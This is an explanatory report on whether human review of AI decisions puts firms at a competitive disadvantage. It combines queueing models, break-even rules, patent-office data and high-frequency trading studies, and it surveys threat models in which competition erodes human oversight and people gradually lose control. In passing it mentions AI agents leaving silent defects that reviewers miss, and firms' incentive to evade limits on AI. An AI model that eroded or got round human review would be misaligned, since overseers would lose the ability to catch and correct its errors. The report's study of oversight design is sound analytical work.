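# Decision speed and the competitive cost of human review

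## The claim that slowness makes human review uncompetitive

Two software companies sell competing products, and at each one an AI coding agent (a program that writes and edits code with little supervision) has just finished the same improvement. At the first company, an engineer must read the change before customers receive it, but she has others to read and doesn't get to it until the next morning. At the second, another AI agent checks the change, and customers have it within minutes. One such delay hardly matters, but if every improvement arrives a day late for years, the first company's managers will probably start to ask whether they can stay competitive while an engineer reads every change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they cannot, and calls the wait "an increasingly unacceptable tax on software teams".

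The engineer's reading is an example of human review, a step in which a person must examine a proposed decision, and can change or stop it, before it takes effect. Many writers on AI expect competition to make companies, armies and governments drop such steps, because people take hours to do what a machine does in seconds. On this view, people could lose control of important decisions even if no AI system turned against them and nobody wanted the result. Whether the view is right depends a good deal on how much of a disadvantage the slowness is, which the best-known statements of the argument do not measure.

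### The argument from competition

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest versions of this claim. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well off. The paper argues that AI weakens that dependence. As "more competitive machine alternatives" appear in almost every role, decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist eventually lose their place to those who do not.

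Kulveit and colleagues describe several competitive advantages of AI labour besides speed. It works without fatigue, its owners can copy it for the price of the computing, and it escapes most of the taxes and rules that apply to employing people. They also expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so a company with strict human oversight would fall behind and might become uncompetitive. They doubt that people could closely supervise AI labour at all, since it would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex. That second worry is about whether review works, and it would apply even to a company with no rivals. The paper does not estimate how much of the competitive disadvantage comes from speed, but its conclusion would follow from the lower cost of AI labour alone.

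An earlier version of the claim mixes time and price in the same way. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a fictional story about a "production web", a group of automated companies that trade with one another until they can operate without any human input. Its analysis of the story attributes this to speed. Companies automate to operate more quickly, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. In the story itself, however, the companies that keep human workers fail because their products cost more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives speed a larger role in its retelling, where companies cannot slow down because their competitors respond to market changes in real time, and executives who try to bring back human oversight put themselves at a decisive disadvantage.

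A company can also drop a review step without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. How much control a company gives up by dropping the step therefore depends on which of these its people keep.

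### Where a person can stand

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Anderson and Fort's *Human Where?* (2022) traces the history of these labels and a fourth, human-out-of-the-loop, and examines the assumptions behind them. The rest of this report uses the labels as defined below.

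- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each decision before it takes effect.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- **Limits set in advance and audit afterwards:** people write bounds on what the system may do, which software enforces while it runs. They later examine decisions already taken, all of them or a sample, with power to reverse them or change the system.

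A bank's payment system could use any of these arrangements. A clerk could approve every transfer. The clerk could instead monitor transfers as they go out and freeze an account if necessary. Or the bank could cap the size of automatic transfers and have an auditor check a sample every week. Only the first arrangement makes every payment wait for a person's decision.

Whether that thinking time does any harm depends on how long the decision can wait. Decision latency is the time from when someone could first make a decision to when it takes effect. The decision window is the time within which the decision still has most of its value. If the window is shorter than a competent human review takes, the decision is latency-bound. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, sets a rule that when the window is no longer than the time a competent reviewer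 needs, the action should be kept within preset bounds instead of joining an approval queue.

Many latency-bound decisions are trivial, such as which advertisement to show while a web page loads. A decision is consequential if getting it wrong would cause serious financial loss or serious harm to safety, rights or security, and many consequential decisions, such as those about mergers or parole, can wait for weeks. The argument from speed is strongest for decisions that are both consequential and latency-bound.

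### Four costs of review

People who call human review too expensive may be objecting to delay, wages, limited capacity or human error. Only delay is a latency problem, and the four problems need different remedies.

Delay consists of queueing delay, which is the time a case waits before a reviewer starts on it, and deliberation time, which is the time a reviewer needs to understand and judge it. Adding reviewers can reduce queueing delay but not deliberation time. In the opening example, the change waited overnight for a reading that took perhaps twenty minutes, so almost all of the delay was queueing.

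Reviewers' wages are a cost even when nobody is waiting. *The End of Code Review* estimates that review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. Wages alone can be enough reason to drop a review step. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines companies checking AI output carefully at first and then, after months or years in which nothing needed correcting, removing the checks "in the name of efficiency". A company whose competitors were all slow would have the same reason to save on wages, so companies' cuts to review are weak evidence that speed forced them to make those cuts.

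*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the capacity limit as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that each needs for a proper examination, and C the reviewer time available. Real review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

Suppose an office's AI systems produce 400 documents a day and each takes fifteen minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, or about seventeen people who can each review well for six hours. Training, tools and hiring all raise C, but *Flow-by-Flow* argues that they cannot raise it as fast as AI output can grow.

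V depends partly on the choice of AI system, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Choosing the second system would cut the reviewers' load by about a quarter.

When demand for review exceeds capacity, either cases pile up or reviewers spend less time on each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an overloaded organisation accept the wait and slow its AI agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. A shortage of reviewers is probably the problem people most often mistake for slowness. A manager who sees a week-old queue may conclude that humans are too slow for the work, when in fact the office has too few reviewers.

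Reviewers also make mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing silent defects (faults that cause no visible failure). They had run generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the faults. In the notation of *Flow-by-Flow*, if an institution produces V outputs per period, each with an error probability p, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, then they miss Vp(1−d) errors per period, and the institution sees only the Vpd they caught. With 400 documents a day, a 2% error rate and reviewers who catch three in four errors, six errors are caught each day and two are missed. At ten times the volume and the same detection rate, twenty are missed.

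Reviewers who are hurried may well be less careful. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when approval requests become too frequent or come under time pressure. A company that hurries its reviewers to cut delay then misses more errors, and the poorer results give it another reason to drop review altogether.

### Three answers

**Slowness is a disadvantage in only a few fields.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that speed is a real human limitation but call it "irrelevant in most areas", because most work needs neither fast reactions nor long calculations at high speed. For the few tasks that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole system.

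Narayanan and Kapoor also think that races to cut safety stay within particular sectors and end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of their own accidents. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example covers few companies. It suggests that caution can win a market, but it does not show that human review can, because a self-driving car does not wait for a person to approve each turn.

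The essay has two larger gaps. It leaves out military AI, where time pressure may be worst. It also addresses whether a task requires speed, whereas the argument from competition is about speed relative to a rival. Choosing a supplier doesn't require quick reflexes, but if a company takes a week to do it, a competitor may buy the stock first.

**Speed pressure spreads to slower fields.** Hendrycks, with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, makes this argument most clearly in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argue that AI speeds up war, and that the faster pace makes AI more necessary. They extend this loop to the economy in a hypothetical story. As AI systems make more decisions and interact more with one another, activity speeds up in most areas of life. People can no longer keep up, so handing over more control looks sensible, which speeds things up further. In this report,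 "tempo contagion" means the process by which one party's faster decisions leave others less time to decide.

Hendrycks adds that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine thinking at that rate would get the equivalent of 11 days for every second a person took. But thinking is often only a small part of the time a decision takes. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time concrete takes to set or the time a court must give the other side to answer.

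Kulveit and colleagues only partly share this view. They argue that trouble in one system will spread to others, since companies that profit from AI will use their money to influence states and culture. In their account, this spread is mainly a loss of human influence, through lobbying and public opinion. That is a reason to think no field is safe from displacement, but it does not show that slow fields will have less time to decide. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the loop as stoppable. It recommends human oversight of key decisions, especially nuclear launch, and coordination among competitors so that they can keep to this standard under competitive pressure.

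**People can oversee AI without approving every action in real time.** Narayanan and Kapoor also hold this view. They agree with the pessimists that if a person must approve every action as it happens, then in most settings either the person starts approving actions without real scrutiny or the arrangement loses to a less safe competitor. But they regard this as one extreme form of oversight among many. Their alternatives include audits, monitoring that brings in a person when behaviour departs from what operators expect, circuit breakers that halt a system at a safety threshold, and designs that keep actions reversible. They expect people to stay in control mainly through market forces, because they think poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly proposes automated policy for low-risk, reversible actions and human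 review for those that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people still have to judge an agent's conduct while it runs. Reviewers who check only its outputs will miss some of its errors. Testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, and thorough testing costs more than most companies can pay. If the paper is right, human review will still cause some delay. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because limits sacrifice some of AI's value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them.

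### What evidence would tell them apart

The three positions are partly compatible, since someone could believe both that speed pressure spreads and that well-designed limits can absorb it. However, they lead to different predictions.

If the penalty is confined, researchers who count consequential decisions should find that few are latency-bound. A single count could not refute tempo contagion, because that is a claim about change. To test it, researchers would need to measure decision windows in a slow field before and after one competitor automates, and separate the effect of that competitor's speed from the effect of its lower prices.

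Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. These figures would show that people are leaving the process, but not why. A company could learn more by adding reviewers. If its disadvantage then disappears, the cause was queueing, and the company can compare the extra wages with what it gained. If the disadvantage remains after the queue is gone, deliberation time may well be the cause.

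Anyone arguing that oversight should move from real-time approval to limits and audits needs to compare losses from the same kinds of decision under each arrangement, and to record how often an audit came too late to undo the damage. Planting errors among the decisions would help show what each arrangement misses.

Counting the remaining review steps shows little about how much review people actually do. According to a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. People are evidently still present in most of these systems. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* observes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing anything, whatever the official procedure. A survey would therefore also have to record how often reviewers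 change a decision.

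## How a review step turns into a competitive loss

An application for a US patent joins a queue at the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Eventually an examiner reads it, searches for similar earlier inventions, argues with the applicant's lawyer and makes a decision. If the examiner approves the application, the inventor gets the patent some years after applying, when it may be worth less. Most review steps cause delays in the same way. A case waits until a reviewer can read and judge it, so the decision takes effect later than it otherwise would have.

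The examiner's work accounts for very little of this delay. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, put the average examination at nineteen hours, including the letters and the interview. The average wait for a first substantive response is now 22 months, according to a law firm's bulletin, Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026). Nineteen hours is roughly half a percent of the about 3,800 working hours in that period. Almost all the rest is time spent waiting in the queue. In April, USPTO (2026) counted 776,995 applications that no examiner had yet opened.

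More examiners would shorten the 22 months but not the nineteen hours of deliberation. The office shortens deliberation whenever it promotes examiners, since each promotion cuts the hours allowed per application by 10–15%. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. As an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. Hurried examiners searched less and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take the longest to prepare. The extra patents were probably weak, because the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application, were less likely to grant their counterparts.

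This result is partly due to patent law, which requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. In an office that refuses by default, rushed reviewers might wrongly refuse applications instead.

### What a late decision loses

V(d) is the value a decision loses when review delays it by a time d. V(d) can take at least four shapes, and depending on the shape, a decision delayed by an hour can lose all of its value or none of it.

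Suppose a company bidding for a contract must submit its offer by noon on Friday. It loses the whole bid if the reviewer finishes at one, but the delay does no harm if she finishes at eleven. With a deadline like this, V(d) is zero up to a certain point and the full value of the decision after it. The company needs a review that is reliably on time, but it gains nothing from one that takes ten minutes instead of two hours if both end before noon.

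In a race with one winner, the limit is set by a rival and nobody knows in advance when it will fall. Suppose two dealers are looking for the same underpriced painting, worth $10,000 to whichever of them makes the first offer. One has found it and is having a colleague check the attribution. If the other turns up at random, r times an hour on average, a delay of d hours costs the first dealer

V(d) = $10,000 × (1 − e^(−rd)).

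If a rival takes an hour on average, a six-minute check costs about $950. If the rival automates the search and takes six minutes on average, the same check costs about $6,300, even though the colleague takes no longer to do it than before. This pattern best fits the argument from competition. However, if both dealers must make the same check, neither loses anything to the other because of it.

Patents lose value gradually while they wait. The USPTO says its studies show that cutting the wait by one week raises a US company's value by about $35,000 on average. The figure comes from a press release about the agency's progress on its backlog, so it deserves some caution. If it is right and every week costs the same, the examiner's nineteen hours cost an applicant about $17,000 and the 22-month wait costs more than $3 million.

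Finally, the time spent on review often has no effect because the work is already waiting for something else. A clerk who receives an invoice on the tenth, payable on the thirtieth, can take a week to check it without making the payment late. Much ordinary work also has a wait during which review can happen, such as when software goes out on the first of the month anyway or a supplier cannot deliver until spring.

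### The break-even rule

Delay is only one side of the account. Let e0 be the share of decisions that are wrong without review, e1 the share that are wrong with it, L the loss from each error and w the cost of the reviewer's time for one case. (These letters are separate from the ones in *Flow-by-Flow*'s capacity rule.) Review pays when

(e0 − e1) × L > V(d) + w.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to settle claims, and each wrong decision costs $10,000. Human review cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, which prevents an average loss of $150 per claim. If the reviewer costs $20 per claim and the delay costs $30, the insurer ends up $100 per claim ahead of an otherwise identical competitor that skips review. Even slow review puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only when the reviewer and the delay together cost more than the errors that review prevents.

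The right-hand side is the whole penalty for reviewing, and latency's share of it is V(d)/(V(d) + w). For the insurer this is 30/50, or 60%. A company with a share near one should look for ways to decide sooner. If the share is near zero, the penalty is almost entirely wages, and a quicker process would not save the reviewers' jobs. A high share does not mean the penalty is large, since latency could account for 95% of a penalty too small to notice.

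Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a criterion for inspecting parts on arrival or between steps of production: inspect either all of them or none, depending on the costs. Parts from a stable process are much alike, so if it pays to inspect one, it pays to inspect them all. Emmanuel Papadakis, an inspection specialist, checked the criterion against cases from manufacturing and found that manufacturers' practice matched it. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every part. In several of Papadakis's cases, factories had still not managed this after a long time, and full inspection seemed likely to continue indefinitely. Companies that expect to need reviewers only until AI improves may have the same experience.

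AI decisions vary more than machine parts do, and a system can often estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, so the rule applies case by case. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, calculated this for a model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assumed that an expert review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. With a perfect reviewer, the system should refer a "warm" prediction only when its chance of being wrong is above one in three, and a "safe" prediction only when that chance is above 1%.

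Selective review of this kind lowered costs in Yu and colleagues' test. The lowest-cost policy sent 31% of days to an expert, chosen only by the model's uncertainty, and cost 0.416 units a day, against 0.596 for a fully automatic rule tuned to the same costs. These totals included the cost of reviewers but not of delay. Based on their figures, delay would have had to cost a little over half a unit per reviewed day to make the automatic rule the better choice.

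Because reviewers make mistakes, human review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases referred for review. In one test, the model was already right on about 93% of those cases, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the results worse, even if they worked instantly and for free.

### Losses that fall on other people

The L in the rule is the whole loss from an error, whoever bears it. A company deciding whether to keep its reviewers will normally count only the part it expects to pay. Suppose the insurer bears $3,000 of the $10,000 loss and claimants bear the rest, which they never recover. Review still prevents $150 of harm per claim, but it saves the insurer only $45 and costs $50, so the insurer drops it. The insurer would have kept review without the $30 cost of delay, but it would also have kept it despite the delay if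 it had counted all the harm.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this as the central market failure of an economy run with AI agents. In its analysis, companies choose how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking them. Insurance requirements, legal enforcement and damage to reputation raise spending on checks by making companies pay for more of the risk. As a company's liability approaches zero, its checking budget falls to the lowest feasible level.

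Competing companies don't necessarily check too little. In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), when all firms check more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner earns less from the extra checking than it would have at a fixed wage. If the firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in checking would leave society better off. With a common risk, checking has the further benefit of making losses less likely. The argument that markets neglect review therefore depends largely on harm that spreads beyond the firm. The model more firmly supports moving a little of firms' spending from AI capacity to checking, which would raise welfare even where adding checking to the same capacity would not.

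Drug patents are a measured example of who pays for review and who gains. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, estimated the effects of giving US examiners 50% more time for "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or the way a patient takes it. About 23,000 such applications arrive each year. The extra hours would cost the patent office about $20 million, or some $850 per application. Better examination would mean fewer and sounder patents, and so fewer lawsuits, which would save about $32.2 million, or nearly $1,400 per application. That central estimate exceeds the cost, but the 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so the extra review might cost more than it saves.

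Delay matters little in this calculation, because about nine extra hours add little to a 22-month wait if the office hires enough examiners to keep up, as Frakes and Wasserman assume. But the office would pay the $20 million, while the companies that avoid lawsuits would keep the $32.2 million. Patients and insurers are also affected, because weak patents keep cheaper generic drugs off the market. One year of longer examinations would bring generics to market earlier by a total of 16.9 years across all approved drugs. But companies might develop fewer new drugs if they expected less protection, and the estimates don't establish how large that loss would be.

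### Why cases wait

Queues form even when reviewers have enough time for all the work, because cases arrive unevenly. A reviewer who has nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save the spare minutes for the rush at eleven. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, to people who review AI output. For one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait before the reviewer starts is

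W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s.

Here s is the average time one case takes, and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, which equals the number of cases per hour multiplied by s in hours. c² measures how much the time varies from case to case (the variance divided by the square of the average). It is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 if the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long.

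Suppose one reviewer receives nine cases per hour and takes six minutes on average to review each, with exponentially distributed review times and gaps between arrivals. The reviewer is busy 90% of the time, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 9 and the average wait is 9 × 1 × 6 = 54 minutes. A related formula for two reviewers who share a queue gives an average wait of about 1.5 minutes.

| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Average wait (minutes) | Reading (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
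|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 9 | 1 | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| 9.5 | 1 | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

With one reviewer, a case takes an hour, 54 minutes of which it spends waiting in the queue. Adding a second reviewer removes nearly all of the wait, but the case still takes six minutes to read.

At $60 an hour, the second reviewer adds $6.67 to the cost of each case and shortens its wait by 52.5 minutes, so hiring her makes sense if an hour's delay costs more than about $7.60 per case. An office that keeps its one reviewer 90% busy accepts the 54-minute wait. Avoiding that wait means having two reviewers who are each idle for 55% of the day, which looks wasteful only if the office is judged by how busy its staff are.

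Hiring more reviewers also helps for less time than it seems to if the work keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that when demand for review grows by a fixed percentage each year, doubling the number of reviewers only postpones the overload, by 2.6 years if growth is 30% a year. In the example, one reviewer would be overwhelmed after about five months and two after about three years. Demand can also jump suddenly. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

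The wait also depends on how much cases vary. If each of the nine cases took exactly six minutes, the average wait would halve, to 27 minutes. AI assistance may well increase the variation. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, doing a task by hand takes about an hour, with little variation. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the person misses and that later takes more than two hours to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more. When one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives a wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it. AI shortens the wait only if the team was already busy more than about three-quarters of the time.

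That comparison assumes the repair work returns to the same team. If it falls on customers, auditors or another department, the team's records will show only the half-hour checks, and AI will look cheaper than it is. Similarly, a company that doesn't hear about its errors will underestimate e0 and L in the break-even rule.

### Busy reviewers and the referral threshold

A long queue also changes what reviewers do. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error and reads it properly only if that chance exceeds

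θ/(κK),

where K is the loss from an error that escapes, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors and θ is the cost of the reviewer's time. When the queue is long, θ is high, because every minute on one draft holds up all the drafts behind it. The threshold rises, so more drafts go through unread, and those above the threshold get a shorter reading.

In a worked example, risky drafts become more common and everything else stays the same. The threshold for checking rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer now approves drafts unchecked even when they have nearly a one in three chance of being wrong. She is minimising the total cost of errors and waiting, not being lazy or careless. Yet she checks less just when there are more errors to find. This result comes from a model, not from measurements of real reviewers, but it fits evidence that patent examiners granted more patents when they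 had less time.

Some organisations let software decide which cases reach a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derived the best rule for a language model that can either answer a query itself or refer it to a human expert with a queue. It should refer the query only if

expected cost of an error > cost of the review + added cost of future congestion.

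The last term covers the extra waiting that one more case adds to the queue and its effect on later referral decisions. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $5. If the queue is empty and another case adds only $3 in congestion costs, the system should refer any answer with more than an 8% chance of being wrong. If the queue is long and another case adds $35, it should refer only answers with more than a 40% chance of being wrong. The system can therefore send a query to an expert on a quiet morning but answer the same query without review on a busy afternoon.

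Saketos and colleagues simulated 50,000 queries using medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts finished each case before the next query arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs down when they were slower. The rule assumes that experts are always right, so the threshold should be even higher if they sometimes make mistakes.

They also point out that the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If it overestimates its accuracy on some type of query early on, it stops referring those queries and gets no feedback that would correct the estimate. Their remedy is to assume the worst about any type of query on which there is little evidence, which sends more cases to experts at the start. A company that abolishes review has the same problem, because it loses its best way to measure e0 and therefore to tell whether abolishing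 review was a good idea.

### Why faster machines raise the penalty

Suppose a job takes ten hours of work and one hour of review. A firm that drops the review finishes in ten hours instead of eleven, which makes it 1.1 times as fast. Few firms would take much of a risk for that. Now suppose AI cuts the work to six minutes, but the review still takes an hour. Dropping the review then cuts the job from 66 minutes to six, which makes the firm 11 times as fast.

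Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a share p of the job becomes N times faster, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/N)

times faster, and this can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Here p is 10/11 and N is 100. A hundredfold improvement in the machine therefore makes the reviewing firm only ten times as fast as it used to be, and no machine could ever make it more than 11 times as fast. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the law to AI-assisted work, with human judgment as the part that does not speed up.

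The factor of 11 matters most when each job has to wait for the result of the last, as when an engineer tries one fix after another. In 110 hours of such work, the old firm completed ten rounds with review or 11 without. With AI, it completes 100 with review or 1,100 without. If the jobs are independent, the firm can run them side by side. Its AI system finishes ten jobs an hour, and ten reviewers can keep up. Review still delays each job by an hour, but the firm delivers as many per day as a rival that reviews nothing.

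The loss from waiting that hour depends on the shape of V(d), and in most cases a faster machine doesn't change it. For example, an invoice due on the thirtieth can still wait. A rival's new speed increases the loss from the same hour only in a race.

The ten reviewers are expensive too. Under the old arrangement, one reviewer could serve ten workers, and review was a small part of the wage bill. Now every hour of machine time requires ten hours of reading, and reviewers' pay may be most of the job's cost. So a faster machine increases the temptation to save both time and wages.

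All of this assumes that the hour of review is fixed. Liang argues that human effort will stay roughly proportional to the size of the task and that better AI will only lower the ratio. In the simulations, a more capable system that corrects many of its own mistakes cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per unit of task, but doubling the task still doubles the effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. One is that checking means looking at the output, which isn't true where automated tests or machine-checked proofs can check it instead.

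Liang's arithmetic also shows how far the proportion could fall. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, a person must check it every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80%. At 99.9%, the person can wait for 223 steps, so a tenfold drop in errors cuts the number of checks about tenfold. If the hour of review also shrank tenfold, to six minutes, dropping it would make the firm only twice as fast. The size of the penalty therefore depends partly on whether machines become reliable as quickly as they become fast.

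## High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares, futures and other assets within fractions of a second. They often chase the same mispriced asset, and the first to act takes the whole gain. People handled most trades as recently as the early 2000s, but computers now do nearly all of that work. The field is therefore useful for studying how competition on speed affects human decisions and how much slow firms lose.

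### How a stale price starts a race

Much of the trading on an exchange depends on market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell the same share throughout the day. A market maker might offer to buy at $49.95 and to sell at $50.00. It earns its money from the five-cent gap, called the bid-ask spread. Each offer stays open until somebody accepts it or the market maker cancels it.

Now suppose that the price of US share-index futures jumps in Chicago, and that the share is suddenly worth $50.04. The offer to sell at $50.00 is out of date, or "stale", and a race begins:

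1. The news reaches the market maker and several rival firms at almost the same moment.
2. The market maker's computer sends a message cancelling the offer, while the rivals' computers send orders to buy at $50.00.
3. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order in which it receives them.
4. If the cancellation is first, the rivals get nothing. If a rival's order is first, that rival buys at four cents below the new value, and everyone else gets a reply that they were too late.

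Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. All the firms saw the same news, so none has secret information. Even so, a market maker as fast as its rivals will usually lose, because it alone is trying to cancel its offer while all the others are trying to buy. With N equally fast firms, its chance of losing is (N − 1)/N, as Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) explain in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*. With six firms, that is five in six. Market makers cover these losses by widening their spreads, which investors outside the races pay.

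### What the races are worth

Ordinary exchange data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used data that the UK's financial regulator had required the London Stock Exchange to hand over. The data contained every message between traders and the exchange about the shares of 350 large companies on 43 days in 2015. These roughly 2.2 billion messages included the exchange's "too late" replies to failed orders.

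The researchers counted a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. The traders' messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, usually within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, only one or two pairs a day would have arrived as close together as those in a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. An average company's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms had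 over 80% of both the wins and the losses. Cancellations won only about one race in ten.

The average race was worth about £2. Together, the races cost 0.42 basis points of everything traded (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). If the cost falls only on trades outside races, it is 0.53 basis points, or about £5 on a trade of £100,000. The total is about £60 million a year in the UK and, if other countries' markets are similar, $4.8 billion worldwide in 2018. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from a single exchange, and it depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race. Aquilina and colleagues tried limits from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and got totals from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

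Latency arbitrage profits of about $5 billion are large for the few firms that share them, but they are a modest part of what investors pay to trade. At 0.42 basis points of trading volume, profits of $4.8 billion imply about $114 trillion of trading. If investors everywhere paid the London average of 3.17 basis points in spreads, they paid about $36 billion in total, and latency arbitrage was roughly an eighth of that. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating it would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Their figure is higher because they compare race profits only with the spreads paid outside races.

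The same data give a rough idea of how much a slower firm loses. The six fastest firms tried to cancel their stale offers in about 35% of the races that affected them, while all other firms did so in under 8%. Yet on all trades that resulted from their standing offers, the six lost an average of 0.09 basis points and the others 0.30, measured against the price shortly afterwards, a difference of about £2 on a £100,000 trade.

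That probably understates the penalty for human review. The slower firms also use computers, and some may be investors who don't need to earn the spread because they post offers to get a better price on shares they want anyway. A market maker that waited for a person to approve each price change would leave its stale offers open for seconds and lose practically every race.

### Why firms keep paying for speed

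Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied one of the simplest such opportunities. Futures on the S&P 500 share index trade in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When one price moves before the other, a trader can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the more expensive one. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to profit from these gaps, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed, even though competition usually drives profits down.

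A firm's speed matters only in comparison with its rivals'. Suppose six equally fast firms share the UK's £60 million a year, so that each makes £10 million, and a faster data link costs £4 million a year. A firm that buys the link alone could win nearly every race and make up to £56 million. A firm that is the only one without the link wins nothing. Buying is therefore the better choice whatever the others do. But once all six have the link, they split the races as before and make only £6 million each, because together they spend £24 million a year on links.

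Trading firms have spent money on microwave links between cities, undersea cables, computers that run trading programs directly in hardware, and rooftop space at exchanges. Budish and colleagues consider this spending a waste for society as well, because it brings only a tiny improvement in how soon prices reflect news that everyone already has.

Overall, though, the move from human to electronic trading made trading cheaper. Indriawan and colleagues cite studies in which spreads fell by 2% after a Swedish exchange let market makers buy faster connections, and by 10% after a Japanese exchange upgraded its system. But they also cite a US study in which spreads fell by 2.6% when rain disrupted some firms' latency arbitrage. Speed seems to help investors when market makers use it to manage their risks, and to hurt investors when other firms use it for sniping.

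### Designs that remove the reward

No firm can leave this race alone without losing money, but an exchange can change the rules for everyone. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and matches them at a single price. It treats orders from the same period as simultaneous, so a market maker normally has time to cancel a stale offer before anyone can accept it.

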